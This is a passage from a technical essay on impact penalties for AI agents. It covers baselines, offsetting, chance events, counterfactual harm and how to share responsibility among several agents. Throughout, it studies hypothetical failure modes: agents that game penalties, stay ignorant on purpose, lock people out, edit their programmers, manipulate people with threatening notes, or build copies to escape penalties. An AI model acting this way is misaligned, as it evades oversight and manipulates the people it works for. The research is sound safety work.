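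Vika proposes two ways to avoid this. The agent can predict what would happen if it did nothing, then pick one state at random from that future as the baseline. Or it can compute a single penalty at the start. For instance, it could choose a random number of steps, predict where its own policy and the no-op would each lead after that many steps, and compare the results. The second method requires a complete model of the environment, whereas a rollout only requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

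Picking a random state needs no such model, but it can bring back interference. In the sushi belt example, every state from before the customer eats contains the dish. An agent that draws one of those states has the same reason to take the dish away as an agent with a starting-state baseline.

Another approach is to make the total penalty depend only on the agent's final impact, as *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022) does. In Naiff and Goel's summary, the penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at step $t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

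$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

Without discounting, the agent receives a penalty of β for opening the door and recovers it by closing the door. Closing the door loses the agent one point, so it does this only if β is greater than one. But with an inaction baseline, the agent also recovers a penalty by returning a rescued vase to the belt. It can also do anything in the meantime without a net penalty, as long as it restores everything by the end. Armstrong had proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment to prevent this.

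### Ignoring reversible changes

The deviation measure can also affect whether the agent offsets its actions. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, an agent penalized using undiscounted relative reachability, which counts only losses of reachability, did not offset even with the inaction baseline, because it could still put the vase back.

The same combination should also make the agent close the door, because nobody can unbreak the vase. It would give an AI that had cured cancer no reason to kill anyone, since curing people doesn't make it impossible for them to die. So it gives the right answer in all of these cases without the designer having to say which effects belong to the task.

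But it ignores everything that can be reversed, however long that would take. An agent could leave the house freezing or pile the furniture in the garden without any penalty. Like other measures that count only losses, it also gives the agent no reason to leave its off switch alone. Counting gains to correct this would bring the offsetting back.

### Agents that restrict their own choices

Armstrong raised another problem in response to Vika's post. He calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent can lose reward for restrictions that don't benefit it.

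In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button eight moves away. The deviation measure is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which is worth 1 the first time the robot stands on a red button. From $n$ moves away, that goal is worth $\gamma^n$, so the robot incurs a penalty whenever its distance from the red button changes. The direct route to the blue button starts seven moves from the red button, comes within three and ends seven away. Its penalties total $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$.

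Suppose the red button is to the south, and the robot can make itself unable to move south for the next $N$ turns. The robot can then reach the red button fastest by waiting in the square on the route directly north of the button until the restriction ends, then taking three steps south. If $N$ is at least 12, this takes equally long from anywhere on the direct route, so walking to the blue button no longer changes the value of the auxiliary goal. The robot incurs one penalty of $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{N+3}$ for restricting itself and none after that.

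With a reward of 10, γ of 0.8 and a penalty weight of 1, the discounted reward for the direct route is 1.68. The penalties reduce this to 1.07 without the restriction, and to 1.50 with a restriction of 12 turns. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.43 for the restriction, even though it never planned to go south and the restriction changes only what it could have done.

Armstrong first presented time-inconsistency as a fault of the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner replied that the starting-state and inaction baselines have it too, and Armstrong's argument now covers all three. Under those two baselines, the comparison robot stays seven moves from the red button. The real robot is penalized whenever it could get there sooner, so it benefits from making sure that it can't. Time-inconsistency is therefore no reason to prefer one of the three baselines to another. Turner added that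 it can be useful if it leads the agent to restrict itself to gaining power in the narrow way its task requires. He also thought that solving it would help with agents that build other agents to act for them.

A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change its penalty by giving up an option. If the measure depended only on the states, like the share of hospital facts that differ, the penalty would work like an ordinary reward and giving up options would not help. But according to the follow-up, whether an agent counts as consistent partly depends on how the designer describes the situation. "The robot cannot go south" can mean that it has one action fewer, or that it is in a state where going south does nothing. Under the second description, the robot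 counts as consistent, although it behaves the same way.

One commenter doubted whether an agent could ever restrict itself without penalty, for instance by breaking its own legs, when the model of its environment doesn't include that action. But adding the action to the model would not remove the incentive to take it, because the calculation above already includes a penalty for it.

Fixing the no-op in advance doesn't help either. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* specifies the no-op for each situation in a contract, so that an operator who has seen the charge can't pick the no-op that makes it smallest. But the robot on the grid changes what it would be able to do afterwards, which doesn't require changing the no-op.

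## Should chance events turn out the same in the no-action world?

The belt tests take place in predictable worlds, so a simulator can compute the no-op's outcome exactly. When outcomes also depend on chance, the designer has to decide whether chance events in the baseline turn out as they actually did. Suppose a vase stands by an open window, and on half of all afternoons a gust of wind knocks it over regardless of what the agent does. The designer could compare worlds with the *same draws*, so that the gust comes in both or in neither. They could use *fresh draws*, so that the wind in the baseline is sampled independently. Or they could compare *distributions*, meaning the probabilities of the possible outcomes with and without the action.

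Let $s(a,u)$ be the state that follows action $a$ when the chance events take the values $u$, and let $\varnothing$ be the no-op. The three penalties are then

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[d(s(a,u);\, s(\varnothing,u))\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\big[d(s(a,u);\, s(\varnothing,u'))\big], \qquad D\big(P(s \mid a),\, P(s \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the gap between two distributions. Let $d$ be 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and let $D$ be the largest gap in the probability of any outcome.

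| What the agent does | Same draws | Fresh draws | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuts the window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smashes the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuts the window, then breaks the vase if a coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With fresh draws and even odds, the expected penalty is the same whatever the agent does. When the odds are uneven, the penalty encourages the agent to interfere. If the wind breaks the vase on 90% of afternoons, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for leaving the vase alone, but only 0.1 for smashing it. The agent minimizes its penalty by making the more likely outcome certain. A designer who simulates the no-op once, with new random numbers, creates this incentive by accident.

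Comparing distributions misses the case in the last row. The vase breaks half the time with or without the agent, so the gap is zero. But on a quarter of afternoons the agent breaks a vase that the wind would have left intact, and on another quarter it saves one that the wind would have broken. The same-draws penalty counts both. The narrow reading requires this penalty because the gust does not depend on the agent.

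### Averages and random seeds

Attainable utility preservation compares expected values, so it has the same limitation. If the gust or the coin toss comes before the agent can act again, the goal of keeping the vase whole has an expected value of 0.5 in both cases.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the method to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The agent holds a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each state, and predicts a belief $b'$ about the state after its action. Let $m_i(b)$ be the expected value of auxiliary goal $i$ under the belief $b$. With $k$ such goals, the penalty is the average change in these expected values:

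$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|m_i(b') - m_i(b)\big|$$

Low impact is fourth of five objectives in a strict order of priority. It comes after deferring to people, preserving the off switch and telling the truth, and before the task.

The no-op in this formula is a symbolic action that leaves the world as it is, so it would also stop the wind. Suppose the vase is whole now but a gust may break it. The expected value of keeping it whole falls from 1 to 0.5 while the agent sorts the post, and the agent is penalized for the drop. Shutting the window removes the penalty, so the agent has a reason to interfere. The problem need not arise in Nayebi's one-round game, where only the assistant and a human act, but it would arise if a designer used the formula in a world that changes by itself.

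In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing average outcomes is not enough to ensure this, because an agent could guard the vase from the visitor, break it on 10% of visits itself, and leave the average unchanged. They therefore suggest judging interference with the *random seed* held fixed, meaning the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events, but they could not say how to do this outside a simulator.

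Even in a simulator, reusing the seed may not be enough, because many simulators take random numbers in order from a single sequence. If the agent's coin toss uses up a number, the simulator uses the next one for the wind, and the gust may vanish even if the agent did nothing to affect the wind. The designer has to tie each draw to an event, such as the three o'clock gust, rather than to its place in the sequence.

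### Counterfactual harm

Outside a simulator, an agent can sometimes infer the hidden chance events from what happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a definition of harm on this procedure. For an action $a$ taken in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm to a person with utility function $U$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\big)$$

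Here $\bar a$ is a *default action*, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced. The formula conditions on the actual outcome $y$ because $y$ gives information about the hidden chance events, which then apply to the default action as well. The maximum keeps only losses, and a matching formula for *benefit* keeps only gains. The default action can be something other than doing nothing, such as a placebo when the question is about a drug, or standard care when the question is about negligence.

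Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are identical, yet doctors prefer treatment 1.

An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* gives a full model in which three hidden traits vary independently among patients. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust, and treatment 2 kills all allergic patients.

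| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If a patient dies after treatment 2, the doctor can infer the allergy but learns nothing about robustness, so the chance that the patient would have lived untreated is one half, compared with zero for a patient who dies after treatment 1. Like the agent with the coin, treatment 2 replaces some of the deaths from the disease with deaths it causes.

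Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Both treatments gain 0.3 in expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no preference between them. They propose maximising $U - \lambda h$ instead, which has the same form as an impact penalty. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm, and prove that an agent with any positive λ never chooses one.

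Another theorem covers *factual* objectives, which score only the action, the context and the outcome. For every such objective, the way outcomes arise can change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful choices, even if the agent retrains. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default and that no action is better than another regardless of the outcome. The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics, where one action does more harm than another in the first environment and less in the second. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both environments, so it must lead to a harmful choice in at least one of them. The theorem does not show that an agent is likely to encounter such an environment.

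An investment example shows how an agent can confuse luck with its own effects. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel everything and return the $80. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if the weight on variance is low and cancels it if the weight is high, because it treats the market's fluctuations as its own effects. The harm-averse assistant makes the trade once λ, its weight on harm, exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so separating luck from effects doesn't by itself make an agent cautious.

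*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of people who do worse under an action that does better on average.

### What a trial cannot reveal

No patient can both take a treatment and go without it, so nobody observes both of the outcomes the definition requires. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 50% of untreated patients recover and 80% of treated patients do. The share of patients who would die if treated but live if untreated could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, since the trial results would be the same across that range.

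*Counterfactual harm* acknowledges that the method needs a causal model, and suggests using the upper bound when no good model exists. That keeps the agent cautious, but the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent that relied on it would lose the reason to prefer treatment 1.

The same difficulty affects the paper's application to real data, a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Choosing a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by 2%. The calculation relies on an assumption about how the random part of a patient's response carries over from one dose to another, and the trials behind the model could not test that assumption.

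*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) proposes a measure that uses only the expected outcome of each treatment taken separately, which trials can estimate. Such a measure gives the two treatments the same score, since their expected outcomes are equal. The paper also objects that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and treatments A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for the first type, 1, 3 and 2 for the second, and 2, 1 and 3 for the third. Two thirds of patients do worse on B than on A, two thirds do worse on C than on B, and two thirds do worse on A than on C. Such cycles matter less for an impact penalty, which compares every available action with the same no-op and gives each a single number.

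Agents may be able to learn some of the models they need. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models that take an observed sequence of events and predict how it would have gone with other actions under the same randomness. They found these models easier to learn than ordinary ones, which predict each sequence from the beginning, when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of an action. For example, an agent that has watched the trees move all afternoon can work out what an open window would have let in without forecasting the wind. Kim and colleagues compare the observed and predicted sequences to separate skill from luck in training, not to penalise impact, but their method partly solves the problem that Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to solve.

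### When every action changes the weather

Giving chance events the same outcomes in both worlds works well only if the agent's actions don't affect those events. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice rather than Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election. But if everything else is held fixed, the choice of breakfast changes which government is elected.

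In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until two worlds that began almost alike are no more similar than two unrelated ones. Using the same random draws in both worlds then has the same effect as drawing independently for each. If the vase's survival depends on whether a gust comes a month from now, and any movement today can change that, every action other than the no-op has an expected deviation of about 0.5.

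Lindner and colleagues argue that this rewards inaction. If the task is worth 1 and every action carries a penalty of 0.5β, the agent does nothing whenever β is above 2. If the designer lowers β, the agent acts, but its penalty is the same whether it sorts the post or smashes the vase. Yudkowsky describes this second problem. An AI that disturbs all the air in the atmosphere whatever it does might as well move the air where it wants, even if that causes a hurricane. It might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb anything.

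Lindner and colleagues note that sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, does little harm because the agent seldom needs them, but sensitivity to ordinary actions, such as moving about, causes problems. Describing the world more coarsely doesn't remove this sensitivity, since even coarse descriptions include the weather. Lindner and colleagues rely on the deviation measure to rate a hurricane as worse than a change in the weather, which again requires a judgement about which changes matter.

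### Counting only foreseeable differences

Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the changes that somebody could predict beforehand, which means comparing probability distributions. If the AI cannot predict the voter, Alice's chances are the same with apricots as with biscuits, and the penalty is close to zero. This method also penalizes deliberately causing a hurricane. An ordinary walk leaves the chance of a hurricane in some region at, say, 1%, while an AI that knows exactly which air to disturb raises it to nearly 100%.

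Yudkowsky worries that this confuses what the agent knows with what happens, and asks whether it would permit an AI to release poison as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on which variables are measured. If a poison kills one random resident of a city of a million, each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in a million, but the expected number of deaths rises by one, which is easy to foresee. The objection succeeds if the AI also removes a hazard that would have killed one random resident, because the expected number of deaths and each resident's risk are then unchanged, as with the coin and the wind.

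If the penalty depends on what the agent can foresee, the agent also has a reason to avoid learning things. Serving apricots incurs the full penalty if the AI has read the voter's diary and learned that they will elect Alice, but no penalty if it hasn't read the diary. Ignorance helps only when the possible effects cancel out. An AI that thinks a barrel has a one in ten chance of containing poison still incurs a penalty for emptying it into a river. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the AI's limited foresight an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects, and that better predictors have a stronger incentive to do nothing. For example, an AI that could compute how each footstep changes next month's weather would foresee a large effect from every step.

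A designer can combine the two comparisons. Let $z$ stand for the chance events that the action doesn't influence. The penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D\big(P(s \mid a, z),\, P(s \mid \varnothing, z)\big)\big]$$

The draws in $z$ are the same in both worlds, and the agent averages over everything else. This afternoon's gust belongs in $z$, so breaking the vase on a coin toss incurs a penalty of 0.5 and sorting the post incurs none. The agent's movements can change next month's gust, so the agent averages over it, and sorting the post still incurs almost no penalty. However, an agent could replace next month's storm with an equally likely one of its own making without penalty. The method also relies on a causal model to decide what belongs in $z$, and fewer draws remain in $z$ further into the future.

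### Replaying a language model

Agents built on language models have an unusual advantage because software generates much of their randomness and can store it. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a score, and a sampler picks one at random, favouring high scores. With the *Gumbel-Max trick*, the sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This leaves each token's probability unchanged, but all the randomness now comes from the added numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records these numbers, changes the prompt and runs the model again with the same numbers.

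Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give an example with two tokens in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a changed prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, a replay with the same random numbers always picks A again, whereas a fresh draw would pick B 30% of the time. If the changed prompt lowers A's probability to 0.4, the replay still picks A two times in three. When nobody recorded the random numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) samples numbers that would have produced the observed text.

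A designer could measure an agent's impact by removing its action from a recorded run and letting everything else continue with the same chance outcomes. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm in systems of several AI agents, replays a recorded run with one agent suppressed and the others free to respond. A faithful replay of the original run almost always reproduces the harm, so the drop in the probability of harm when the agent is suppressed is roughly the chance that removing the agent would have prevented it.

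*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines what a language-model controller would have done, and what would have followed, if its user had worded a request differently. Its method can replay the language model's random numbers, but the environment's aren't recorded and have to be inferred from what happened. The environment model is typically a black-box simulator, which rules out standard inference methods.

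Replaying random numbers token by token can also preserve the agent's choice of token but not the meaning of that choice. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. The stored random numbers favour the token "2", so the replay makes a cautious agent more likely to face the lion. If the counterfactual has an extra option, there is no stored number for it.

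Their solution is to describe each action by a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, such as whether it is courageous. The method infers the unobserved chance factors behind that feature, works out the feature's value in the new situation, and picks an action that fits. In one test, they altered the language model GPT-2 XL so that biographies it had written about men became biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-by-token replay and in 4% with their method. In a test on the emotions expressed in Reddit comments, the figures for the same model were 32% and 2%. When another language model chose the features, the emotion-test figures rose to 54% and 27%.

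These results are partly guaranteed, because the tests measure whether the chosen feature stays the same, which the method is designed to ensure. The models are also small by present standards. But the fault the tests revealed in token-by-token replay would affect an impact penalty too. If removing an agent's message adds one word near the start of a colleague's reply, every later random number is used for a different word, and the rest of the reply may differ as much as if it had been sampled again with new random numbers. The penalty would then count this random variation as the agent's impact.

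## How should other people, backup agents and copies be treated?

A stored random number can determine what a gust of wind or a language model's next word would have been, but not what a person would have done, because people notice what an agent does and respond to it. Since their response depends on the agent's action, it is part of the agent's impact under the narrow reading. This made no difference for the robot with the cart, because the staff ignored the robot.

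Suppose instead that the robot parks a supply trolley in a ward, which changes 2 of the 100 facts about the hospital. The nurses then rearrange the ward around the trolley, which changes 12 more. With the inaction baseline, the penalty is 0.14. If the robot locks the ward before the nurses arrive, only the trolley and the lock differ from the baseline, so the penalty is only 0.03 and the robot has a reason to lock the nurses out.

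Turner calls an agent *clingy* when it avoids having effects itself and also stops other people from having them. For example, an agent might cause a small forest fire in California by lighting it, by persuading somebody to light it, by provoking somebody without meaning to, or by setting off a long chain of events that ends with a person striking a match. People assign very different amounts of blame in these cases, but Turner suspects that this is mostly because they can't foresee much. For an agent that foresees everything, the cases are the same, since in each one the fire happens if and only if the agent acts. If such an agent is penalized for every fire, it will take precautions against anybody who might start one.

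Yudkowsky describes an extreme case of the same problem, in which an AI edits its programmers so that they act as if it had done nothing. If the AI had done nothing, the programmers would presumably have started looking for the fault, so the edited programmers would go on debugging a machine that works. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. An AI that plans over several tasks could more subtly steer its programmers towards giving it tasks with less impact.

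### Excusing what people choose

Turner's solution is to model people as players in a game. The players are a human H, who can stand for everybody else, and a machine M. Both act at every time step and see what the other did on earlier steps. Let $\pi$ be a player's policy, and let $\pi^{:t}$ be the policy of following $\pi$ for the first $t$ steps and doing nothing afterwards. Then $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ is the set of all side effects, immediate and delayed, that follow if H follows $\pi_H$ and M follows $\pi_M$. Turner assumes that M can identify every relevant agent and predict all of them perfectly.

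If each player acts only once, M is responsible for the effects that would be missing if it had done nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

When H (the nurses) and M (the robot) act repeatedly, the nurses can respond to what the robot does. Turner's next version uses a comparison world in which the robot does nothing, but the nurses behave as if it had carried out its plan. The nurses therefore rearrange the ward in both worlds, and the robot's penalty falls from 0.14 to 0.02. This comparison is unrealistic, because nurses have no reason to move beds around a trolley that isn't there.

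Holding a person's actions fixed in the comparison world fails when those actions depend on something the agent did. Suppose an agent M pushes a vase to the left and a person H then decides to break it, which H could not have done if M had left the vase alone. In the comparison world, M doesn't push the vase, so H swings at an empty spot and the vase survives. The impact measure therefore penalizes M for H's decision.

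Turner's final version goes step by step. One way to write it is

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)\;\cap\;\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t}) - \text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t-1})\Big]$$

where H's policy stands for what H actually does. For each step $t$, M runs two simulations that differ only in whether it takes its action at that step. Both continue to the end, so they include physical consequences that arrive late, but they leave out anything H does after step $t$. When H breaks the vase, M's push is already in both simulations and M pays nothing for the breakage. The intersection at the front removes effects that never happen. Without it, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would pay for a broken vase, because the vase breaks in the simulation where M stops after the push. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not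 with the number of people.

The ward robot now receives a penalty of 0.02 for its trolley and has no reason to lock anybody out. But suppose its task is to clear a storeroom, which changes 30 facts. The penalty is 0.30 if the robot does the work itself, but only 0.01 if it leaves a note telling the nurses to do it and the note changes one fact, even if the note contains a threat.

Turner describes this as a trade-off between two assumptions. If the agent is responsible for everything that follows from its actions, it has a reason to take away other people's autonomy. If people are responsible for their own choices, the measure is useless against an agent that can manipulate them. A rule in between would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who sees what the agent did and decides to break a vase. Turner saw no way to do this without judging which kinds of influence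 are acceptable.

One commenter doubted that the first assumption leads to clinginess, because keeping people in stasis is a very large effect. A penalty for human reactions might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. That depends on the deviation measure. A measure that counts changed facts counts the lock on the ward as one change, and the lock prevents twelve others. Turner replied that counting "stopping people from having effects" as an effect would give the agent a strong reason to offset its actions. The commenter saw a different trade-off, in which the stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, and comparison with inaction from the start does the reverse.

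### Two pumps and one flood

A second agent can cause the measure to miss an impact even if that agent doesn't react to the first. Suppose two pumps are running, and either one alone would flood a room and change 40 of 100 facts. If the first pump had stayed off, the second would have flooded the room anyway, so the first pump's penalty is 0. The second pump's penalty is 0 for the same reason. But their joint impact is 0.40, because the room would be dry if both had stayed off.

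An impact penalty measured against inaction can fail to restrain an AI if another agent would do the work in its place. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with first noticing this problem, and illustrates it with two AIs that share a task. If either fails, the other takes over the whole job. Each reasons that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so the penalty restrains neither. An AI could create this situation itself by building a backup during one task. The pair then does what the AI would have done alone, so the backup adds no impact. On the next task, each can reason that the other would do the work anyway. A designer could penalise the AI during the first task for the backup's effect on later penalties. But an AI that minimises its impact across tasks has a reason to influence which tasks it gets.

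Turner guessed that a better rule for dividing responsibility might use some equivalent of the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Let $v(S)$ be the share of facts that change if only the agents in the group $S$ act. Imagine the $n$ agents joining one at a time, and let $P_i$ be the group already present when agent $i$ joins. The agent's share is the change it makes on joining, averaged over every possible order:

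$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

The pump that joins first adds 0.40 to the joint impact and the pump that joins second adds nothing, so each pump's Shapley share, averaged over both orders, is 0.20. Shapley shares always add up to the joint impact. Agents in identical positions get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference to any group gets zero.

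A penalised agent could also exploit the shares, because they shrink as more agents join. With ten pumps, each pump's share is 0.04. If the reward for running is 0.10 and β is 1, a single pump stays off because its penalty would be 0.40, but ten pumps all run and flood the room. An agent that builds nine copies of itself therefore cuts its own penalty by 90%, unless the designer adds the copies' shares to the builder's. The shares also don't depend on which agent did the work. If the second pump is on standby and starts only when the first one fails, its share is still 0.20 even when it has moved no water.

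Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide a penalty among robots that are harmless separately and harmful together. In their example, warehouse robots carrying large shelves block a narrow corridor when several enter it at once. They consider the Shapley value too expensive for a few hundred robots, because it requires checking every combination. Instead, a central monitor asks how far each robot could have reduced the joint penalty $R_N$ by changing only the features that it controls and that matter to the harm. The size of a robot's shelf matters, for example, but its position doesn't. The blame $B_i$ for robot $i$ is

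$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s)$$

where $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $s'$ ranges over the states that robot $i$ could have brought about.

For the two pumps, $R_N$ and $R_N^*$ are both 0.40 and neither pump can reduce the penalty alone. Each pump's $b_i$ and blame are therefore both 0.20, which matches the Shapley value. But every robot that can't reduce the harm has the same $b_i$, whether or not it contributed. If the monitor also covers a cleaning robot on another floor, each of the three robots gets 0.13. The formula suits the corridor example better, because a robot there can clear the way by carrying something smaller.

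Researchers have also combined Shapley shares with causal models. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews this work and assigns responsibility to individual players when outcomes depend on chance.

### Suspending the backup

The definition of causation that makes Suzy's throw a cause of the broken bottle offers a different solution, because it holds the backup inactive. Philosophers distinguish *preemption* from *overdetermination*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case where two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and the other is prevented from operating, as with the standby pump. In overdetermination, both routes operate, as when both pumps run.

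The definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who revised it several times. Their original version let people test an action under a *contingency*, a possibly false supposition about other variables. If we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's throw decides whether the bottle breaks, so it counts as a cause. But if we suppose instead that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw decides it, so it would count as a cause too, although his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl added variables for whose rock hit the bottle, and a condition that the outcome must still occur when the action is restored under the contingency. This excluded Billy's throw, but others kept finding counterexamples.

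Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only contingencies that hold variables at the values they actually had. Take an outcome that occurred and a set of variables $X$, such as the switch of one pump or the switches of both. Let $Y(x', w)$ be 1 if the outcome would still occur with $X$ changed to $x'$ and some other variables $W$ held at their actual values $w$, and 0 if it would not. Then $X$ is an actual cause if some choice of $x'$ and $W$ gives

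$$Y(x', w) = 0$$

and no smaller part of $X$ passes the same test. When $W$ is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. Anything that passes that test is also a cause under all three versions of the definition.

The standby pump didn't run, so a contingency may keep it off. If the first pump had been off too, the room would be dry. The first pump is therefore a cause of all 40 changed facts and gets a penalty of 0.40. The standby pump would be a cause only if we supposed that the first pump was off, when it was actually on, so its penalty is 0. These penalties are better than the narrow reading's 0 and 0, or the Shapley value's 0.20 and 0.20.

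When both pumps run, neither alone is a cause of the flood under this definition, because each was actually on and no admissible contingency turns one of them off. The two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each pump *part* of a cause. He thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts. A designer then has to decide how much to penalize an agent for being part of a cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a degree of responsibility that depends on the size of the cause and on how much of it belongs to the agent. By that standard each pump is half of the cause, which again suggests 0.20.

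Some contingencies also seem more reasonable than others. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of what normally happens, and cited evidence that people more readily imagine changes to the exceptional parts of a story than to the routine ones. It is natural to imagine the second pump off if somebody switched it on by mistake this morning, but much stranger if it has run every day for ten years. In the second case, a designer who follows ordinary judgement would be less willing to attribute the flood to the first pump. Halpern also argued that no list of far-fetched contingencies drawn up in advance, without regard to what actually happened, could solve the problem.

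*A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) restricts counterfactuals to what an agent could have done. In one example, an alarm sounds too late for a human operator to respond. Setting "the operator aborts" to true in a causal model removes the accident, even though nobody could have acted in the time available. The framework therefore gives each agent a set of variables it controls. An agent may change each variable only once, and only if the rules permit the change, given what the agent can observe, and the agent has enough resources to make it. An alternative is available to an agent only if a sequence of such changes leads to it.

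The main example is an emergency switch that pauses a system once $k$ of $n$ people approve. Suppose three of five must approve, an attack is under way, and nobody has approved. One approval isn't enough, so no single person could have prevented the loss, but any three could have done so together if the approval period was still open and each had the resources to approve. An ordinary causal model also lets us set "the system is paused" directly, which none of the five could do.

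For the pumps, this rules out penalizing the first one by supposing that it had switched off the second. The first pump controls only itself, so it could not have prevented the flood alone, although the two could have done so together. The proposal identifies the group that should be held responsible for the 0.40 but not how to divide it between the pumps. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that adding members to a group never reduces the number of alternatives it has. They also prove that deciding whether a group had a suitable alternative within a given number of steps is NP-complete. Checking a proposed sequence of steps is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

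### What suspension overcounts

Keeping the backup off in the baseline penalizes the agent for effects that the narrow reading misses, but it also overcounts them. If each pump's penalty for the flood is calculated as though the others didn't exist, two pumps receive a total penalty of 0.80 for a change of 0.40, and ten pumps receive a total of 4. The total therefore doesn't measure how much the world has changed.

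The backup may also have effects of its own. Suppose the second pump is also draining the laundry room, which changes 10 more facts. In a comparison world with both pumps off, the laundry room is still wet, so the first pump's penalty rises to 0.50 even though it didn't drain that room. Applying Halpern's test to one fact at a time avoids this, because the first pump isn't part of any cause of the laundry room being dry. A deviation measure that needs a whole baseline state, such as relative reachability, can't be applied one fact at a time.

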